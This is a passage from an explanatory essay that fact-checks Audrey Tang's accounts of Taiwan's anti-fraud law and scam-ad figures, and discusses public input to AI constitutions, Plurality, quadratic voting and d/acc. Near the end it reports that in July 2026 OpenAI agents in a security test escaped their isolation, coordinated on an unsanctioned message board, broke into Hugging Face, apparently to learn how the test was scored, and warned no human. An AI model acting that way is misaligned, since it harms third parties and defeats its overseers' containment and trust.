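Tang has since told a more dramatic version, in which the text messages asked people what Taiwan should do "together about deepfake fraud", meaning scams that use AI-made likenesses of real people. Tang says that more than 85% of the participants were happy with the resulting bundle of policies, that the other 15% could live with it, and that it therefore became law.

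The ministry's published results do not support this account, although the poll and the law have points in common. None of the policy proposals in the results mentions fraud or advertising. Participants rated the proposals separately instead of approving a bundle, and the 14.5% who did not support fines were either neutral or opposed. The ministry wrote only that the views of the public and the companies would "correspond to" the Cabinet's draft anti-fraud act. Tang had also been more cautious in May 2024, saying that three major suggestions had made it into the draft.

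The process was also slower than in Tang's summary, "From broad listening to law in two months." The Cabinet approved the draft on 9 May, less than seven weeks after the poll (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content*, 2024). The legislature passed it on 12 July, almost four months after the poll. The rules on checking and disclosing who pays for an advertisement took effect only on 1 January 2025.

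Several ministries worked on the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act. The Ministry of Justice said in a July 2024 press release that it had drafted the act and three related bills, while the Executive Yuan said it had made the Interior Ministry and others responsible for the legislation. MODA consulted the platforms during drafting. It is unclear when the work began, but the package also lengthened prison sentences and set rules for police surveillance devices (Chin, *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams*), so officials probably did not start all of it after 23 March. The legislature had already raised the maximum prison sentence for deepfake fraud to seven years in May 2023 (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan amends criminal law to curb fraud using deepfakes*, 2023).

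The act covers large advertising platforms. In September 2024, MODA listed those of Google, LINE, Meta and TikTok. Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* describes the act's requirements. Platforms must verify who places and pays for each advertisement, show this information to users and label any deepfake of a person. They must also publish a yearly transparency report. Platforms have 24 hours to remove or block a suspected scam after the authorities notify them of it. A platform that fails in these duties may have to compensate victims jointly with the advertiser. Fines run from NT$200,000 to NT$10 million, or more in serious cases, and the government can slow or block a platform that persistently refuses to comply.

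Fines and labels for AI-made content were popular in the poll, so the poll may have helped Tang defend those parts of the bill. There is much less reason to think it produced the rest of the bill, because participants did not rate identity checks for advertisers or compensation for victims. Those provisions probably put the most pressure on platforms.

### Have the scams stopped?

Enforcement began slowly. Taiwan News reported that in 2025 the police complained of an "endless loop" in which they kept finding scam advertisements and Meta removed them only after a notice, and that MODA had not yet imposed a penalty. In May 2025 MODA fined Meta NT$500,000 for each of two advertisements that did not disclose who had placed and paid for them (數位發展部 [MODA], 2025). The English release, *Ministry of Digital Affairs Imposes Legal Sanctions on Meta*, omits a zero from the amount. MODA fined Meta NT$15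 million for 23 more cases in June. In August it fined Meta another NT$2.5 million for slow removal, according to Focus Taiwan's *MODA fines Meta NT$2.5 million over delayed fake ads removal* (2025).

Scam advertisements have become much rarer. The ministry's scans found 77,484 high-risk investment advertisements in the worst week of 2024 and an average of about 388 a week in June 2026, a fall of 99%. Advertisements impersonating someone fell by 98%, from 38,139 to about 670 a week, according to MODA's *United Against Fraud* (2026). Falls this large are hard to dismiss, although measuring from the worst week makes them look somewhat larger and the scans count only what they detect.

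Fraud losses have fallen less than fraudulent advertisements. Monthly losses from telephone and online fraud fell 71% in the two years after August 2024, and losses from investment scams fell 89%, according to police data reported in 魯闍's *數字會說話！「打詐有成」兩年財損狂降71% 一頁式購物暴增733%成新威脅* (2026). But losses from fake online shops and posts selling goods rose 733%, to about 9% of the total. Some fraudsters may have moved to a method that the new rules catch less easily. Losses for 2025 still exceeded NT$89.3 billion, or about NT$245 million a day, according to 三立新聞網's *全台一年遭詐893億！警政署長曝1關鍵示警* (2026).

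Tang's description of the problem as "all but solved" therefore goes too far. In one talk Tang says impersonation advertisements fell by more than 94%, but in another applies that figure to deepfake investment scams themselves. The figures also don't isolate the act's effect, because officials also credit checks at bank counters and faster action on suspicious accounts, and the ministry's scanning began in December 2023, before both the poll and the act.

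Some of the enforcement also fits poorly with the account of a consensual solution. Tang has said that Taiwan turned to an assembly because a country with as much internet freedom as it has "simply cannot do top-down censorship". Since 4 December 2025 the government has restricted access to the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, which had refused its security demands. Fraud cases on the platform were 80% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, but the block also keeps out lawful users.

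### Writing a constitution for a chatbot

AI companies have tried similar consultations, and they have more direct control over how the results are used. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a written "constitution". In the original method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles. It then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and those choices become a training signal for the final model.

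In 2023 Anthropic and CIP asked about 1,000 American adults to help write such a list, in an experiment they called Collective Constitutional AI. The sample roughly matched the population by age, sex, income and region. Participants used Polis to submit 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and to cast 38,252 votes. They fell into two opinion groups but agreed on most statements.

Staff at the two organisations then discarded irrelevant and duplicate statements, kept those with enough support across both groups, merged similar ideas and reworded the results as instructions for choosing between two answers. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartial information and accessibility, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

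Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people who chatted with them found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, including disability and physical appearance. These results show that an ordinary group of people can produce principles good enough to train a working model. They are weaker evidence that the public's principles reduce bias, because two training runs can differ by chance.

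In 2024 Anthropic took a principle on respect for disability rights from the experiment and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. But the company has so far treated public input as a source of suggestions. It chose which idea to adopt, and its own staff wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts.

In May 2023, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched Democratic Inputs to AI, a program that gave ten teams US$100,000 each to design ways for the public to help set rules for AI. In one of the projects, Recursive Public, vTaiwan worked with the British think tank Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute to adapt its own methods to AI governance. OpenAI said at the outset that it did not intend the experiments to bind its decisions.

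OpenAI returned to the idea in August 2025, when it compared the views of more than 1,000 people in different countries with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. People largely agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI's staff proposed changes, then adopted some and rejected or postponed others. Neither company ignored the answers, but each kept control of the questions and the final text, and neither owed participants the formal reply that a successful petitioner on Join receives.

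### vTaiwan and the AI basic law

vTaiwan took up AI regulation itself at its December 2024 roundtable. By then the National Science and Technology Council, the government's science agency, had already published a draft AI basic law. The draft, from July 2024, set out seven principles, among them human autonomy, transparency and accountability.

The legislature passed the AI Basic Act in December 2025 and kept the draft's seven principles at its core. Those principles cannot have come from the vTaiwan roundtable, which took place five months after the draft. The roundtable could have influenced later changes to other clauses, but any influence is hard to trace because ministries are not required to respond to vTaiwan.

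## What does Plurality propose, and does it answer the risks of AI?

Plurality is Tang and Weyl's programme for technology that helps people cooperate across social differences. Tang's part grew out of the consultations in Taiwan. Weyl started from economics, with a plan that relied much more on markets.

### From markets to groups

In *Radical Markets* (2018), Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner proposed new rules for property and voting. Owners would name a price for what they own, pay tax on that price and have to sell to anyone who offered it. For public decisions, they recommended quadratic voting. Each voter receives a budget of credits to spend across several questions, and n votes on one question cost n² credits. A voter with 100 credits can cast ten votes on a single question, or five on each of four.

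Because the credits needed are the square of the number of votes, each extra vote takes more credits than the last. The first vote takes 1 credit, but going from nine votes to ten takes 19. People stop when another vote is no longer worth the credits to them, and because the credits needed for each extra vote rise steadily, someone who cares twice as much stops at roughly twice as many votes. The result shows how strongly people feel, which neither Polis nor an ordinary election records. Taiwan's government used the method to help choose the winners of its Presidential Hackathon, a contest for projects that address public problems. According to Plurality, each winning team received a small projector that showed the president handing over the award, which helped the team persuade agencies to cooperate.

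Quadratic voting only works as intended if people act separately. One person who spends 100 credits gets ten votes, but four friends who spend 25 credits each get five votes each, or 20 in total. A party or a company could organise this without breaking any rule.

Quadratic funding is even more vulnerable to coordination. Weyl devised this way of sharing out matching money with the economist Zoe Hitzig and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum. The organisers add up the square roots of a project's donations and square the total to get the amount it receives. A hundred donations of $1 bring in $10,000, while a single donation of $100 brings in only $100. If two people secretly control a project and give it $1,000 each, it receives (√1,000 + √1,000)² = $4,000, so they make a profit of $2,000. Larger donations would make them more. Buterin acknowledges in *Plurality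 philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024) that two colluding donors can extract an unlimited amount. His fix limits the matching money that any pair of donors can generate.

Weyl came to reject the assumption behind the earlier designs, that society consists of separate individuals and that the ties between them are a nuisance. He explained his new position in *Why I Am a Pluralist*, a 2022 essay on the website of RadicalxChange, the foundation he had started to develop the ideas in *Radical Markets*. The essay defines pluralism as a social philosophy that supports diverse social groups and cooperation between them.

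For voting, this means agreement among people who are already alike should count for less. If the four friends belong to the same club, a system could pool their spending and give them the ten votes that one person would get for 100 credits. Four strangers from different backgrounds would keep all 20. The friends may be repeating a judgement they formed together, so support from unconnected people is better evidence that a proposal has broad value. The consensus score in Polis is based on similar reasoning.

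One drawback of the discount is that somebody has to decide who is alike, which requires data about people's associations. Another is that it could weaken a close-knit minority's influence on the question that affects its members most, because they will naturally vote together.

### The book and its third way

*Plurality* (2024) contrasts three directions for technology. Under what Tang and Weyl call technocracy, AI and a small elite produce great wealth and share it, perhaps as a basic income, while everyone else has little say. Libertarianism relies on property, contracts and ambitious founders, and people protect themselves mainly by leaving systems they dislike. The book's alternative is digital democracy, which uses the internet to gather far more input from citizens than an election can and to strengthen the groups they belong to. In Buterin's summary, Weyl thinks technocracy risks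 authoritarian rule, libertarianism risks conflict and existing democracy risks stagnation.

The book's account of cooperation draws on the sociologist Georg Simmel. A person in a modern city may work with one group, worship with another and support a football team with a third. Simmel thought that such combinations make people individuals, since hardly anyone else has the same one. Opponents on one issue therefore often have something else in common, and a well-designed system can search for it. Tang compares social differences to fuel that needs an engine.

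The main proposals are deliberation tools such as Polis, quadratic voting and funding, identity systems that draw on a person's relationships, and new forms of property. The property proposals include taxes that come with a duty to sell, much like those in *Radical Markets*. Weyl seems to have changed his theory of society more than the tools he proposes.

Tang and Weyl wrote the book in public, on the code-sharing site GitHub, and gave up copyright in it. Contributors earned credits, which they could use to vote on changes and prioritise problems. Buterin supplied a passage on why physicists cannot predict three orbiting bodies exactly but can describe trillions of particles by their temperature. Tenzin Yangtso, another writer, worked with more than 70 contributors, according to SayIt's *Platform Originals* (2026). The project shows that the methods can help a large group produce a long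 text, but it was an easy test because most people who volunteer for a book like this already sympathise with it.

### Many small AIs

Weyl argues that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because corporations, religions and democracies can do things no individual can. He thinks AI becomes dangerous when engineers separate it from people and it loses the feedback that would keep it stable (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, 2025). This is a useful reminder that AI works within institutions, but it does not remove the usual worry about superintelligence. That worry concerns machines that no longer need human cooperation, whereas a corporation can do very little if all its staff leave.

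Tang wants many small AI systems that communities own and control. *Plurality and 6pack.care* (Tang, 2025), a talk at Google DeepMind, names them after the *kami* of Japanese tradition, spirits that each belong to one place. An AI that looks after a river would have no authority over the forest. Its builders would cap its resources and give it an expiry date, and it would need fresh democratic approval to take on anything else. *Kami* (Tang, 2026) describes Tang's own version, which keeps its memory and rules on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of RAM and lets its user replace the company that supplies the underlying model.

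Tibetans in Dharamsala, the Indian town where the Dalai Lama lives, are already building something similar. They adapt Google's small Gemma models to single tasks, such as translating Tibetan or converting its spoken varieties into correct written Tibetan. Supporters abroad donate computing power.

Tang and Caroline Green, a researcher at Oxford, have turned this idea into six principles, the "6-Pack of Care". They draw on the political theorist Joan Tronto, who treats care as a continuing relationship in which the person receiving it can say whether it helps. One of their examples is a chatbot that helps people apply for emergency cash after a flood. *Attentiveness* means that it accepts voice notes as well as text, keeps the original words beside any translation, and shows people how it used what they said so that they can object. The other principles, as Civic AI, the project's website,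 lists them, ask further questions about such a system:

- *Responsibility*: who is accountable if it fails?
- *Competence*: does it work in practice, and can it fail safely?
- *Responsiveness*: can the people affected contest a result and force a repair?
- *Solidarity*: do its surroundings reward cooperation and let people leave?
- *Symbiosis*: does it stay local, and will it shut down when its job is over?

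Most of these would improve any public service, with or without AI. Only the last depends on keeping AI small.

"Reverse alignment" is the newest part of the programme. Weyl, Evans and White (2026), in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, use the term for redesigning institutions, skills and laws so that societies can use AI safely and share its benefits. They want, for instance, permanent records of government decisions made with AI, and credentials that prove someone is a real person without revealing their identity. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could do harm if courts and legislatures are not ready for it. Tang, more ambitiously, wants institutions to take on the distributed form of the internet and neural networks. The practical proposals do not depend on that analogy, because a court needs a record of how an official used AI whether or not the court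 resembles a network.

In September 2026, a Japanese television programme asked Tang whether it was time to put the brakes on AI. Tang replied that not everything needs to slow down and that translation, for example, should speed up, but that computing power meant for systems nobody understands should go to uses that people know to be safe (Tang, 2026, *BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*). This would drastically slow the companies building the most advanced models, and it would require an authority strong enough to redirect their computers, a power that small community systems lack.

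Tang said that harm can be very serious without causing extinction. If an attack destroyed the tools that countries use to work together online, the next pandemic could be dozens of times worse, because each irreversible harm makes others harder to contain. This argument gives people who disagree about extinction a shared reason to act, but it doesn't settle how much a government should sacrifice to avoid extinction, which depends on how likely extinction is.

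### Buterin's support and his doubts

Buterin introduced d/acc in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" as an answer to people who wanted to accelerate all technology. According to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained, the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. Buterin (2025) adds "democratic" in *Vitalik's new article*, a translated repost of "d/acc: one year later". The idea is to speed up technologies that make people harder to attack without putting a central power in charge of protecting them. Examples include vaccines, secure software and better ways of checking information.

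Polis and Cofacts fit this description well because they can help a public resist manipulation without an official censor. Tang also counts Taiwan's response to scam advertisements as d/acc, but it fits only partly because the anti-fraud law also relies on the government's power to punish platforms.

Buterin sees *Plurality* as a possible answer to a question of his own about how people who value freedom should deal with a world that needs far more shared infrastructure than before. He helped invent quadratic funding and contributed to the book, so he is not an outside judge. But he has serious doubts about some related ideas. He began work on Ethereum hoping to find a mathematically optimal way to govern it, and five years later had worked out why none can exist. In "My techno-optimism" he also considered the hope that many AIs of similar strength would keep one another in check, a balance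 much like the one Tang's plan needs. He worried that this balance is unstable, because Ethereum had needed constant deliberate effort to stop any one program from dominating its network.

Vitalik Buterin does not expect defensive technology to be enough by itself. "d/acc: one year later" also proposes legal liability for those who use, deploy and develop AI, and a "soft pause" built into computer hardware that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99%, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025). The pause would be a highly centralised emergency measure, even though d/acc favours decentralisation.

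*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* doubts that the approach can last, because it depends on people building only technology that meets the criteria, and on their successors still doing so in 2200, when incentives may favor other technology. Buterin has still kept developing the idea. At the TED conference in 2026, as Tang recalls it, he imagined an AI inside every encrypted conversation, loyal to the relationship between the people in it rather than to any one of them.

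### Can it make powerful AI safe?

Even if an assembly agrees on excellent rules, a model may not follow them. One commenter on Tang's DeepMind talk called the 6-Pack a supplement to safety research that left the core problem unsolved, and pointed out that its list of risks omitted rogue AI. Tang largely accepted the distinction. Making one system loyal is "vertical" alignment, while the 6-Pack deals with "horizontal" alignment, which means keeping many loyal systems from driving their users into conflict. Tang adds that good governance makes failures easier to see and reverse even when the technical work is imperfect.

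The events of July 2026 support the commenter. During a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tang describes them as a cult that had talked itself into seeking immortality, and stresses that not one agent warned a human. "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", by the evaluator METR (August 2026), gives a more ordinary main motive, which was apparently to learn how the test was scored. About 1,200 of the agents, supposedly isolated, had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Probably no public assembly would have approved of this, so more agreement about values would not have helped. The isolation also failed, which counts against a plan that relies on outside limits to contain AIs. The episode gives more support to Tang's demand for independent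 checks and complete records.

Even if every kami stayed within its bounds, somebody else could build an AI that did not. Another commenter argued that bounded AIs are not a stable equilibrium, because any group that drops the limits gains a huge advantage. Tang replied that this is true where attack is easier than defence, and that d/acc aims to change those conditions until cooperation becomes the stronger strategy. A third commenter thought many specialised systems might win anyway, since constantly retraining one enormous network takes a lot of energy. Tang also hopes local models can do everyday work at about 1% of the cost of the most advanced ones.

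Lower costs may well win over users, but they give a company or a government no reason to stop building the most powerful system it can. In Tang's reply, the safety of small AIs also depends on defence getting ahead of attack in time, and Buterin himself wants an emergency brake in case it does not. This is the weakest point in the programme's answer to the most extreme risks.

Deliberation also takes time. At the August 2026 event, Tang was asked whether a carefully written rule would be out of date before it took effect. Tang answered that rules tied to one capability expire quickly, but a pedestrian's right of way holds however fast the cars go. Tang's answer was that the law should require developers to say which version of a model is running, who authorised it and where people can appeal. In *All of Audrey Tang's Comments + Replies*, Tang also cites the pandemic as evidence that societies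 can act quickly once they recognise a large harm.

The point about lasting rights is convincing. The point about the pandemic does not help with irreversible harm, because people would feel the harm too late to prevent it. Tang also says that finding common ground on Uber took three weeks, but turning it into working institutions took three years. Public deliberation could set limits in advance, but specialists with the power to stop a release would have to enforce them.

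Political theorists have a different complaint. Chantal Mouffe, for example, has long argued that every political consensus excludes some people, and that presenting it as reasonable to all hides their exclusion. Tang concedes that few drivers knew about the Uber consultation and that some people who needed to be heard may never have appeared on the map. Local control can also hide power. One commenter imagined a community whose AI had persuaded its members to accept extreme cruelty, and asked whether its neighbours could intervene. Civic AI itself warns that bounded systems can become insular.

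Tang's answer is that people can support the same action for different reasons. A conservative Christian who wants to protect God's creation and a climate activist who wants to protect nature for future generations can back the same measure. People also belong to several communities, so no single local AI should control their whole lives. Searching for overlap works when there is one that people can accept. When one side has to lose, as in a dispute over who pays or who holds office, the search may favour those who already have what they want. RadicalxChange's *On Reverse Alignment* records that some participants at an August 2026 meeting on reverse alignment preferred to organise power without advanced computing, for instance by campaigning in school districts for fairer electoral boundaries.

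Taiwan may also be an unusual starting point. Tang says its methods worked because civil society, including the research academy that hosted g0v's hackathons, had more legitimacy than the government from the start, and that this would be hard to create elsewhere. Tang's figures for the change in Taiwan also need care. In the DeepMind talk, Tang said trust in the government rose from 9% in 2014 to over 70% in 2020, but in the July 2026 keynote Tang used the same numbers for approval of the government's digital services.

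Tang replies that other countries can adapt the example without copying it. In Japan, the engineer Takahiro Anno used AI to collect proposals from the public, and his party, Team Mirai, won more than 2.5% of the national vote and a seat in parliament. In California, more than 1,400 state employees contributed over 2,600 ideas on government efficiency. These cases show that the tools attract users and politicians outside Taiwan, but not that they improved decisions. Weyl and colleagues point out that similar coalitions formed around "smart cities" just over a decade ago and that most struggled to deliver.
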